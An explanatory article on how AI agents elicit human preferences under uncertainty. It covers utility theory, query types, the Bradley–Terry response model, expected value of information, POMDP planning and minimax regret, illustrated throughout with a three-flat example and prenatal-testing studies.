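# Preference elicitation under uncertainty: how artificial agents learn what people want

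## What is a preference, and how can a machine measure one?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers, by asking or observing, in order to make a decision for them or advise them on one. Economists and decision analysts developed the classic methods for interviews with human clients. Computer scientists later adapted them for software that plans trips, suggests products or helps a patient weigh a risky procedure. Such software is an agent, meaning it acts or advises on someone's behalf. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (Hines, 2011) gives the example of a travel planner. If the traveller strongly dislikes missing connections, the planner should not suggest a flight that lands shortly before the next one leaves. But preferences are private, and the planner starts out knowing little about them.

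An agent learning what a person wants faces two kinds of uncertainty. The outcome of a choice is uncertain, since a flight may run late. The person's preferences are also uncertain, since the agent does not know how much an hour in a departure lounge matters to this traveller. Economists developed utility theory mainly for the first problem, and designers of agents have borrowed it for the second. The agent keeps a preference model, which is its current estimate of what the person wants, including how uncertain that estimate is. It updates the model after each query, meaning any question it asks the person. It also needs a response model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to answers and how often those answers are wrong.

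### Preference, ranking, utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "somebody prefers X to Y". "This flat is nice" is not a preference because it doesn't compare the flat with anything. A person strictly prefers X to Y if they consider X better, and is indifferent if they consider the two equally good.

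Some economists have defined preference as only a pattern of choice. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), instead take it to be a judgement that explains choices. The difference matters in practice for an agent because, on the second view, an answer or a purchase is only evidence of a preference and can be misleading.

Preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or considers them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one they prefer. After three trades with a dealer, the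 collector has the original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can then repeat the cycle. Completeness is harder to defend. Plenty of people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. People also often don't need a complete ranking, since someone who knows which of five objects is best can choose it without ranking the other four.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If the numbers record only order, any numbers in the right order will do. For a person who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk, 3, 2 and 1 are as good as 100, 0 and −8. Order is enough for choosing a drink, but not for choosing between gambles. Suppose one coin flip yields an outcome with utility 2 or 4, an average of 3, and another yields one with utility 0 or 5, an average of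 2.5. The first flip looks better. Yet changing the 5 to 10 leaves the order of all four outcomes the same and raises the second flip's average to 5, so the second now looks better. An agent that must choose among risky plans therefore needs numbers that also record the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

### How gambles measure strength

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that a person's attitude to gambles can supply those distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example has three holidays, from least to most preferred: Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The person then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. They take the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0. Suppose they stop caring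 which they get at p = 3/4. The expected utility of the lottery, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their chances, is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok also has utility 0.75. If they had stopped caring at p = 0.1, Bangkok's utility would be only 0.1, even though the ranking of the three cities would be the same.

This procedure is the standard gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that it works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that for any three ranked outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, so the question about Bangkok has an answer. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two options never reverses the preference between them. If all four conditions hold,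 there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and the function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Temperature scales have the same exception. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are fifty and sixty-eight degrees Fahrenheit, so the ratio changes, but a temperature halfway between the two stays halfway. Likewise, if Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok has to get 4, because it must stay three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Calling one holiday "twice as good" as another makes no sense on such a scale, and the theorem doesn't justify comparing one person's utilities with another's.

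Utility is measured on the assumption that people maximise it, which is somewhat suspicious. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends the assumption by arguing that measuring any hidden quantity relies on theory in the same way. Normally we work out the best choice from a person's desires, but here we assume the person chose best and infer the desires from the choices. If no utility function fits the choices, the measurement will reveal that. This happens fairly often, since people's answers to questions about gambles can be inconsistent, but the method at least makes clear what a number for strength of preference would mean.

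People also face standard gambles outside the laboratory. Hines describes a university bookshop that offers a student $30 now for a used book, or $80 if the book sells on consignment and nothing if it doesn't. The student thinks a sale is 70% likely. If $0 has utility 0 and $80 has utility 1, a student who takes the cash must value $30 at 0.7 or more, nearly twice the 0.375 it would have if utility were proportional to dollars.

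### Attributes, weights and three flats

Most decisions involve outcomes with several features, which it is natural to score separately. An additive utility function scores each feature on its own scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. *Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a car. Red scores 1.0 for colour, with weight 0.2. Two doors score 1.0, with weight 0.3, and 280 horsepower scores 0.7, with weight 0.5. The car's utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

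We can compare methods using a smaller case, in which someone is choosing among three flats and cares only about the commute and the rent. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the commute matters relative to the rent. Flat A has the best commute and the highest rent, flat B has the worst commute and the lowest rent, and flat C is moderately good on both.

| Flat | Commute score (weight w) | Rent score (weight 1 − w) | Utility |
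|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Flat A is best when w is above 0.6. Flat B is best when 1 − w is above 0.6, so when w is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, flat C is best, although it does not have the best commute or the best rent. The agent lacks only the value of w, which it could measure with a standard gamble. The person would choose between flat A for certain and a lottery between an ideal flat with the best commute and rent (utility 1) and one with the worst of both (utility 0). The chance of the ideal flat that makes the person indifferent between flat A and the lottery equals w.

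Additive utility makes the strong assumption that the value of a good commute doesn't depend on the rent. One coin flip could decide between the ideal flat and the dreadful flat, and another between flat A and flat B. Each flip gives an even chance of a good commute and an even chance of a low rent, so additive utility values both at 0.5 and treats them as equally attractive. A person who could put up with a long commute or a high rent, but not both, would refuse the first flip, and no value of w can represent that person. Boutilier's remedy is generalised additive utility, which scores interacting attributes together. In one of his examples, the buyer prefers red for a two-door car and blue for a four-door one, so colour and number of doors share a single table of scores.

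The additive assumption greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Boutilier's car has three colours, four door layouts and three engines, so there are 36 possible cars. With the best and worst fixed at 1 and 0, giving every car a separate utility requires finding 34 numbers. The additive form requires six: four intermediate scores and two weights, since the three weights sum to one. With ten attributes at five levels each, there are nearly ten million outcomes, but the additive form requires only 39 numbers.

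Even 39 standard gambles make a long interview, and each asks for a precise probability that few people could give with confidence. Boutilier concludes that the effort of complete elicitation may outweigh its benefit, and that an agent can often find the best decision without it. He cites a system that Chajewska and colleagues built in 1998 for decisions about prenatal testing. It covered 22 possible outcomes and 18 testing strategies, but only four of those strategies were optimal for anyone in its database of patients' utilities. Telling four groups of people apart takes far fewer questions than measuring 22 utilities. Similarly, the agent with the three flats needs to know only which of three ranges w falls in, not that w is 0.73.

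### What each kind of question reveals

The kinds of query, shown below for the flats, differ in how much an answer narrows down what the person wants and in how hard the answer is to give.

| Query | Example | What the answer reveals about w |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is flat A, from 0 to 100? | A direct value, if the person uses the scale as the agent assumes |
| Comparison | Flat A or flat B? | Whether w is above or below 0.5 |
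| Choice from several | Which of the three? | Choosing A puts w above 0.6 |
| Standard gamble | What chance of the ideal flat would make the lottery as good as flat A? | The value of w |
| Bound on a parameter | Flat A, or a lottery with a 70% chance of the ideal flat? | Whether w is above or below 0.7 |
| Free text | "I can't face an hour on the train." | That w is probably high; how high depends on the agent's reading |

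Hines considers it a tremendous burden to rate every outcome with a utility, and much of the information would go unused. With a bound query, the person answers a yes-or-no question instead of a hard numerical one. Each answer reveals little, but an agent that always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it every time, so ten truthful answers pin w down to within a thousandth. Comparisons are easier still, since they involve no lottery. In a problem with many attributes, the agent learns from each comparison that one weighted sum is larger than another. A choice from k options yields k − 1 such inequalities.

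There is no ready-made formula for inferring preferences from free text. *GUIDE* (2026) is a decision-support system that uses a language model. It converts a typed statement into evidence for or against different preferences, then uses that evidence to update the same probability distribution that its structured questions update. It limits how much any one statement can change that distribution.

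### Allowing for mistakes

So far each answer has been a fact about the person. Real people misread, hesitate and change their minds, most of all when two options are close. The commonest response model for comparisons allows for this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of choosing a over b depends only on the difference between their utilities:

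P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)) / T))

When the two utilities are equal, the chance of choosing a is one half, and it approaches 1 as a's utility rises above the other option's. The temperature T sets how noisy the answers are; many versions leave it out, which is equivalent to setting T = 1. A person with w = 0.7 has utility 0.7 for flat A, 0.3 for flat B and 0.6 for flat C. With T = 0.5, the value in *GUIDE*, this person picks A over B 69% of the time, because the gap in utility is 0.4, but A over C only 55% of the time, because the gap is 0.1. With T = 0.1, the figures are 98% and 73%.

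Adding the same amount to every utility changes none of these chances. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes this ambiguity in a common way, by requiring the scores to sum to zero. Doubling every utility does change the chances if T is held fixed. The model therefore also measures strength of preference, but it uses how consistently a person chooses, while the standard gamble uses the risks they will take. The two measures need not agree. For example, someone may always pick the cheaper of two identical train tickets and still care very little about the difference.

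Developers use the same formula to train language models on human judgements. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit a neural network that gives each response a utility. The formula's main limitation is that it assumes a single consistent ranking. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

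### A set or a probability distribution

An agent that has asked a few questions still does not know w, and it has two main ways to represent what remains open.

One method is to keep the set of all utility functions that fit the answers. At the start, every w from 0 to 1 is possible. If the person picks flat A over flat B, the agent discards every value below 0.5. This rules out flat B, which is best only below 0.4, and leaves A and C. With more attributes, the possible weights form a many-sided region and each answer cuts off a part along a flat boundary, which is why such methods are called "polyhedral". *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) does this with queries that compare a guaranteed outcome with a lottery. One wrong answer can permanently discard the true utility function. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate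 Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that there is one true utility function and that there are no errors in the person's answers or in the record of them. If someone picks A over C, which requires w of at least 0.6, and then B over C, which requires at most 0.4, no possible value of w remains.

The other way is to hold a probability distribution over utility functions and update it by Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies the probability of each value of w by the chance that a person with that w would have given this answer, then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose it begins with all values of w equally likely. Flats A and B then each have a 40% chance of being the best, and flat C has 20%. After the person picks A over B, with the Bradley–Terry model at T = 0.5, the chances are 61% for A, 20% for C and 19% for B. Flat B could still be the best because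 the answer might have been a slip. The contradictory pair of answers that emptied the set leaves this distribution nearly uniform, as it began.

To use a distribution, the agent must start from some prior probabilities and assume a noise level, and both affect the result. With T = 0.1, the same single answer would give 79% for A, 20% for C and 1% for B. A set requires neither assumption, but it doesn't show which of the remaining values is likelier, so an agent that uses one needs a rule for choosing without probabilities. As T shrinks towards zero, the probabilities approach 80% for A, 20% for C and 0% for B, and the values of w that keep any probability are exactly those in the set, from 0.5 to 1.

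## Which question is worth asking when the agent holds probabilities over preferences?

An agent that holds a probability distribution over someone's utility function can judge a question by whether the answer could improve its decision enough to justify asking. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) built a procedure on this idea in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. The agent starts with a prior, the distribution it holds before the person answers any questions, and finds the option with the highest expected utility. If it expects to lose very little by recommending that option, it does so and stops. Otherwise it asks the question whose answer it expects to improve the decision most, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and looks for the best option again.

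### Choosing on the average

The first step is easier than it looks, because the agent doesn't have to consider each possible utility function separately. Suppose decision d leads to outcome s with probability p(s | d). The expected utility of d is then

EU(d) = Σ p(s | d) × E[u(s)]

where the sum runs over the outcomes and E[u(s)] is the average utility of outcome s across all the utility functions the agent considers possible. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so one number per outcome is enough. In the example of the three flats, with every w from 0 to 1 equally likely, flat A has an average utility of 0.5, flat B also has 0.5, and flat C has 0.6. An agent that had to choose now would choose C.

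An agent can choose a flat using only the average of w, but it needs more than the average to decide whether to ask a question. For example, an agent that knows w is 0.5 and an agent that thinks w is equally likely to be 0 or 1 would both pick flat C, because the average is 0.5 for both. The first agent would gain nothing by asking, while the second would find out which of A and B has utility 1 and gain 0.4 in utility.

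Averaging over utility functions also assumes that their scales are comparable. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so 0.6 under one possible function need not mean the same as 0.6 under another. The flats example puts every function on the same scale by giving the ideal flat a utility of 1 and the worst flat 0, whatever w is. This assumes that the difference between those two flats matters as much to someone who cares about the commute as to someone who cares about the rent. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, acknowledges that the averaging needs such "calibration assumptions" and suggests that readers who are uneasy with them think of the numbers as expected money instead.

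### What an answer is worth

The expected value of information of a question is the average improvement in the decision that its answer would bring. For each possible answer r, the agent works out which option it would then choose and how good that option would be. It weights these figures by the chance of each answer and subtracts what it could get without asking:

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × max EU(d | r) − max EU(d)

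If the agent asks "flat A or flat B?", a truthful person picks A when w is above 0.5 and B when it is below. If they pick A, w lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75, so the agent recommends A and expects a utility of 0.75. If they pick B, the same reasoning gives 0.75 for flat B. Without the question, the agent would have chosen C, with an expected utility of 0.60, so asking raises expected utility by 0.15.

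An agent that knew w exactly would always choose the best flat and average 0.76. Perfect knowledge of w is therefore worth 0.16, and asking one easy comparison gains nearly all of that value. The table below gives the value of some other questions, and its last column is explained later.

| Question (truthful answers, w anywhere from 0 to 1) | Expected utility after the answer | Value of the answer | Information gain, in bits |
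|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the three? | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.52 |
| A or B? (is w above 0.5?) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| A or C? (is w above 0.6?) | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| A, or a lottery with a 90% chance of the ideal flat? (is w above 0.9?) | 0.635 | 0.035 | 0.47 |

A yes-or-no question about w could use any of the infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable threshold is always a point where two options tie, so the agent needs to compare only those points. For the flats, they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The proof assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are statistically independent, and when they are not, Chajewska and colleagues use an approximation.

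Mistakes make answers less valuable. Under the Bradley–Terry model with T = 0.1, "A or B?" is worth 0.14 instead of 0.15. With T = 0.5 it is worth only 0.04, because a person who picks A might easily prefer B, so following the answer has an expected utility of only 0.64.

The agent also needs to know when to stop. Chajewska and colleagues use the expected loss, which is the average difference in utility between the current recommendation and the one the agent would make if it knew the person's utility function. Before any question, recommending flat C has an expected loss of 0.16. A truthful answer to "A or B?" reduces the loss to 0.01, because the recommendation is then wrong only if w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent stops once the loss is below 0.02, one question is enough. One question is still barely enough with T = 0.1, but with T = 0.5 the loss after one answer is 0.12, so the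 agent must ask another.

Expected loss is also the most the agent could gain from further questions, however many it asks. Once it falls below the burden of answering a single question, asking any more wastes the person's time.

### Information that changes nothing

Now suppose the agent has already learned that w lies between 0.41 and 0.59. The question "A or B?" still halves the range, but flats A and B each have a utility of at most 0.59, while flat C's is 0.60. The answer therefore has no value, because the agent will recommend C whatever the person says.

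Another way to score a question is by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is larger when probability is spread more widely. An answer that halves a uniform range yields one bit. "A or B?" therefore scores one bit whether w lies between 0 and 1 or between 0.41 and 0.59, although it is worth 0.15 in the first case and zero in the second.

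Abbas (2004), in *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation*, selects questions by information gain. At each stage the algorithm picks the question that most reduces the entropy of the distribution over the person's utilities, aiming to find all of them in the smallest expected number of questions. This is wasteful if the agent has a single known decision to make, but sensible if it will later make many decisions that it can't yet foresee. For example, someone who is flat-hunting this week may want help choosing an office next year, and the exact value of w could matter then.

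### Testing the method on prenatal decisions

Chajewska and colleagues tried their procedure on the choice of a prenatal test, a kind of decision that the 1998 system described earlier also addressed. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is riskier than amniocentesis, but in the researchers' account it is also more accurate and available earlier. Doctors often recommended testing to every woman over 35, as if they all had the same utility function. In the researchers' model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

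An outcome in this model combines the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew and whether she could have another child. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes. The data were the utility functions of 51 women interviewed for an earlier study. The researchers divided the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four and tested the procedure on the fifth. They did this for each possible age of the mother, and the ranges below are across ages.

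| | Looser stopping threshold | Expected loss below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average actual loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest actual loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A handful of yes-or-no questions is a very light burden for a problem of this size. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) reports that conventional interviews in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, and that practitioners found inconsistent answers much more common after the first few questions. The original interviews covered 22 outcomes, and only 51 of the 70 women completed them.

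The adaptive questions were also easier. People make most of their mistakes close to the point of indifference. A conventional standard gamble has to find that point, but the adaptive procedure can move to another outcome after a single answer. On average, its first question was 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point on the probability scale, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13.

In one of the worst cases under the looser threshold, the recommendation was 0.28 worse than the best available, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. A stopping rule based on expected loss allows this because it limits only the average loss across the people the agent thinks it might be advising. (Minimax regret, the subject of the next section, limits the worst case instead.) The test also favored the method by taking answers from utilities already on record, so nobody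 got tired or changed their mind halfway through.

### Looking more than one question ahead

The procedure scores each question as if it were the last. Computer scientists call this myopic, and it can fail badly when no single answer would change the decision but several together would.

Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes, the first six arranged in a circle. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes in the circle, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities between 0 and 0.1. The agent considers all six neighbouring pairs equally likely to be the one the person loves. Each pair has a risky decision that yields one of its two outcomes with equal probability. A seventh, safe decision always yields the seventh outcome, which has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

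The safe decision has an expected utility of 0.75, against 0.35 for any of the risky ones. If the agent asks whether the person loves outcome 2 and the answer is yes, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision has an expected utility of 0.725, still below 0.75. If the answer is no, four pairs remain, and the risky decisions have a lower expected utility than after a yes. Every question therefore has an expected value of zero, so a myopic agent asks nothing and makes the safe decision. Yet two or three truthful answers would identify the pair and raise expected utility to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, so the agent would give up about 0.05 to gain 0.20.

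The expected loss is 0.20 before any questions, which would at least reveal the problem here. But an agent that wanted to continue would have no way to choose a question, because they all score zero. Information gain would give the agent a reason to ask whether the person loves outcome 2, since that question yields 0.92 bits. However, it would slightly favor asking whether the safe outcome's utility is above 0.75, which yields a full bit but does nothing to identify the pair.

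Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model for acting in steps when the true state of the world is hidden. The hidden state here is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The agent has two kinds of action. A question has a cost and produces an answer, possibly a mistaken one. A decision ends the process and pays the agent the person's expected utility from it. If P is the agent's current distribution, the value of being in that position is

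V(P) = the larger of max EU(d, P) and max [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) × V(P after r) ]

The first maximum is over decisions and the second is over questions. The cost of question q is c(q), and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of the good questions that might follow it. The agent needs no separate stopping rule, because it stops when deciding now is worth more than asking the best question.

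The flats example has the same difficulty on a small scale when answers can be mistaken. Suppose T = 0.5 and the agent considers asking "A or C?". If the person picks A, flat A's expected utility rises only to 0.59, so the agent would still recommend C, as it would if the person picked C. The question is therefore worth nothing on its own. But if the agent can ask twice, and the two answers err independently, two answers of A raise flat A to 0.66, and two answers of C make flat B the best choice at 0.63. Asking twice raises the expected utility from 0.60 to about 0.62. A person asked the same question twice in a row may repeat the first mistake, so the agent would need to vary the wording or wait.

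The full calculation is very hard because there are infinitely many possible distributions P and V has no simple formula, so Boutilier fitted an approximation to V in advance. In a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the fitting took over three hours on a computer of the time. After that, choosing each action took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was crude. The agent usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones, and on the seven-outcome problem it sometimes kept asking after it knew enough to make the best decision. Boutilier presents the results as preliminary. They show that planning ahead can find questions that a myopic agent misses, but not that it works better in practice.

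### When a recommendation is also a question

Online shops usually recommend several products and let the customer choose, and they learn something about the customer from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, proved that, at least for the next step, a shop doesn't have to compromise between showing products the customer will probably like and showing products that will make the customer's choice informative.

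They score a set of options in two ways. Its value as a recommendation is the expected utility of whatever the person picks from it. Its value as a query is the expected utility of what the agent would recommend after seeing that pick, which might be something outside the set. Here are the two scores for pairs of flats, with truthful answers and w anywhere from 0 to 1:

| Pair shown | Value as a recommendation | Value as a query |
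|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| B and C | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Flats A and B are the best pair both to recommend and to ask about, even though flat C is the best single recommendation. A website that listed the two flats with the highest expected utility would show C and one of the others, which is a worse pair for both purposes. A good set contains something for each kind of person the customer might be, so C, which is acceptable to everyone, is less useful here than two flats that different people would love.

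The proof starts from the fact that a set's value as a query is always at least its value as a recommendation, since the agent can recommend the item the person picked or something better. It then replaces each item in a set with whatever the agent would recommend if the person picked that item. If the set is A and C, a person who picks A should get A. A person who picks C has a w below 0.6, averaging 0.3, and should get flat B, so the new set is A and B. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the new set's value as a recommendation is always at least the old set's value as a query, here 0.75 against 0.74. So if some query were better than the best recommendation set, replacing its items would produce a recommendation set better than the best one, which is impossible.

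This also speeds up the search, because good recommendation sets are easier to find than good queries. With 506 options, searching directly for the best query took two weeks, while repeating the replacement step until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds. The faster method can miss the best set, but it did well in the researchers' simulations. The theorem also means that, among questions of this kind, the agent never needs to ask about hypothetical products, since some set of real ones is always at least as informative.

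All this assumes that people pick the option they like best. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that the result still holds if people pick each inferior option with the same small probability, provided the agent may show fewer than the maximum number of options. A shorter list can be better because each added option gives people another chance to make a mistake.

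If people make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, more often when options are close in value, the best recommendation set is only approximately the best query. Mistaken picks can lose at most about 0.28 × T in utility for a pair and 0.46 × T for three options. For a pair, that is a small loss of 0.03 when T = 0.1. When T = 0.5 it is 0.14, almost as much as the 0.15 that "A or B?" gained with truthful answers, so the guarantee is of little use for people who answer that erratically. The result is also myopic, because it identifies only the best next question. A different first question might be better for someone who will answer five.

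### Where the prior comes from

The agent needs a prior distribution before it asks its first question. The flats example treated every w as equally likely, which is simple but ignores whatever the agent could have learned from earlier clients. Chajewska and Koller estimate the prior from a database of such people. They assume that the population consists of several types, and that utilities within each type follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Their method finds the types and their typical utilities together, even if some answers are missing. When a new person answers a question about one outcome, the agent also learns which type the person probably belongs to, and therefore something about every other outcome.

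A model with three types fitted the prenatal data better than a model with one. The researchers warn that their database was too small to treat the types as real features of the population. They also had to build separate models from standard gambles and from ratings on a visual scale, because the two methods are known to give very different utilities for the same person. A prior learned from ratings could therefore mislead an agent that asks about gambles.

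In *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Guo and Sanner describe an agent that also learns from previous users but doesn't sort them into types. Its prior links utilities to the features of both users and items, so the agent can apply what it knows about earlier users to a new one and ask fewer questions.

A database can easily misrepresent the next client. The women in the prenatal study came from counselling sessions at one San Francisco centre. Chajewska and Koller also mention evidence that people who have lived through an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A prior built from one group would be wrong for the other.

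The damage from a wrong prior depends on how confident the agent is in it. Suppose the agent is sure that w lies between 0.41 and 0.59, and the person's true w is 0.9. The agent recommends flat C, with a utility of 0.6, when flat A would have given 0.9. It calculates an expected loss of zero, so it doesn't ask anything. Even if it did ask, no answer could help, because updating by Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

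Leaving some room for doubt helps only a little. If the agent puts a 95% chance on that narrow range and a 5% chance on w being anywhere from 0 to 1, the most valuable yes-or-no questions are whether w is above 0.6 and whether it is below 0.4, each worth just 0.004. If the burden of asking is greater than that, the agent doesn't ask, and the person still loses 0.3. A prior that is too vague does less harm, since the agent mostly just asks more than it needs to. In the prenatal tests, the initial distribution was very broad and the expected loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the agent tended to keep asking for too long and seldom stopped too early.

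The expected loss can't reveal a bad prior, because the agent calculates it from that same prior. Chajewska and Koller suggest that the agent check its model by asking the person a few questions whose answers it thinks it can already predict. If the answers are very unlikely under the model, the person may be tired or confused, or may want something unusual. In either case, the agent should ask more questions before it recommends anything.

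## How can an agent limit its worst mistake without such probabilities?

An agent with no trustworthy prior can keep every utility function that fits the person's answers and judge each option by its largest possible regret under any of them. Regret here means the utility the person loses when the agent chooses that option instead of the best one available, not how the person feels afterwards.

The calculation has three steps. Let U be the set of utility functions that are still possible. Pairwise regret is the most the person could lose if the agent chose option x when it could have chosen y:

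R(x, y) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)]

The maximum regret of x is its pairwise regret against the worst rival:

MR(x) = max over y of R(x, y)

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose maximum regret is smallest:

MMR = min over x of MR(x)

For the three flats, with w anywhere from 0 to 1, the figures are:

| Agent chooses | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
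|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The worst case for flat A is w = 0, when A is worth nothing and B is worth 1. Flat B has the opposite problem at w = 1. Flat C is never more than 0.4 below the best flat, so the agent chooses C.

Now suppose the person picks flat A over flat B, so w is at least 0.5. The worst case for A becomes w = 0.5, where flat C would be better by 0.1. C could still fall short of the best flat by 0.4, because w could be 1, so the agent switches to A.

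A more cautious rule compares the lowest utility each option could have. An agent using it would stay with flat C, which is certain to give 0.6, because A might give only 0.5. That choice protects the person from a loss of 0.1 but exposes them to a loss of 0.4.

To use regret, the agent must compare losses under different utility functions, so it still needs all those functions on a common scale, as it did for averaging.

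### The worst case or the average?

If every w is equally likely, an agent that maximises expected utility also starts with flat C and moves to A after this answer. But the two rules can disagree. Suppose w is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Expected utility favours flat A, which scores 0.9 against 0.6 for flat C. Minimax regret favours C, because A could be worse than the best flat by 1, while C is worse by 0.4 whichever value of w is right. The person therefore accepts a certain loss of 0.4 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 1, and the agent would still choose C if that chance were one in a million.

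That is hard to justify if the agent knows the probabilities. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, defend the rule for agents that don't. They argue that reasonable priors for a wide range of users are hard to find, and that calculating with such priors inevitably involves approximation. Upper and lower limits on a utility are usually much easier to obtain.

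Maximum regret is also an upper limit on the expected loss, whatever the true probabilities are. For example, flat C's expected loss was 0.16 when every w was equally likely, well below its maximum regret of 0.4. A low average loss doesn't help a person who gets a bad recommendation, however. Boutilier and colleagues mention that clients using automated elicitation in procurement have objected to probabilistic assurances for this reason, and wanted a firm limit on how much money they might have saved by answering more questions.

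One objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change which option it does choose. Suppose w lies between 0.25 and 1 and only flats A and C are available. Flat A has a maximum regret of 0.35 and flat C has one of 0.40, so the agent chooses A. Then flat B comes on the market. B has a maximum regret of 1, so the agent won't choose it. But at w = 0.25, B would be better than A by 0.5, which raises A's maximum regret to 0.5, and the agent switches to C. Someone who chose fish over steak and then switched to steak on hearing that the restaurant also served chicken would seem confused. Expected utility can't produce such a reversal, because each option's score doesn't depend on the other options.

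Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced minimax regret, could not offer a categorical defence of it, and critics often call it too cautious. Boutilier and colleagues reply that the caution matters little if the agent can ask questions, since a fairly small number of answers can bring maximum regret close to zero. Their reply assumes that the answers are true. When maximum regret reaches zero, the recommended option is the best one for every utility function in the set, so the two rules no longer disagree.

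### Finding the worst case among billions of options

Three flats require only six comparisons, but Boutilier and colleagues built a car-rental problem with 26 features and almost 62 billion possible cars, far too many to compare in pairs.

If utility is generalised additive, a car's utility is the sum of entries from small tables, each covering a few features. The agent has an upper and a lower limit for every entry. To find the pairwise regret of car x against car y, it takes each table where the cars have different entries, subtracts the lower limit of x's entry from the upper limit of y's, and adds up the results. Tables where the cars share an entry add nothing. If both cars are red, for instance, a table for colour alone adds no regret, even if the agent knows nothing about the person's taste in colours.

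The agent then has to find the car with the smallest maximum regret. It does this by constraint generation, a standard technique in operations research that works with a short list of rivals instead of all 62 billion:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list.
2. Search all the options for the rival that would make that choice most regrettable.
3. If this regret is larger than the figure from step 1, add the rival to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

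Suppose the list of flats contains only B. The agent provisionally chooses B, which has a regret of 0 against itself. In step 2, the agent finds that A could be better than B by 1, so it adds A to the list. Against A and B, flat C has the lowest maximum regret, 0.4. The agent searches again, finds no regret above 0.4 for C, and stops.

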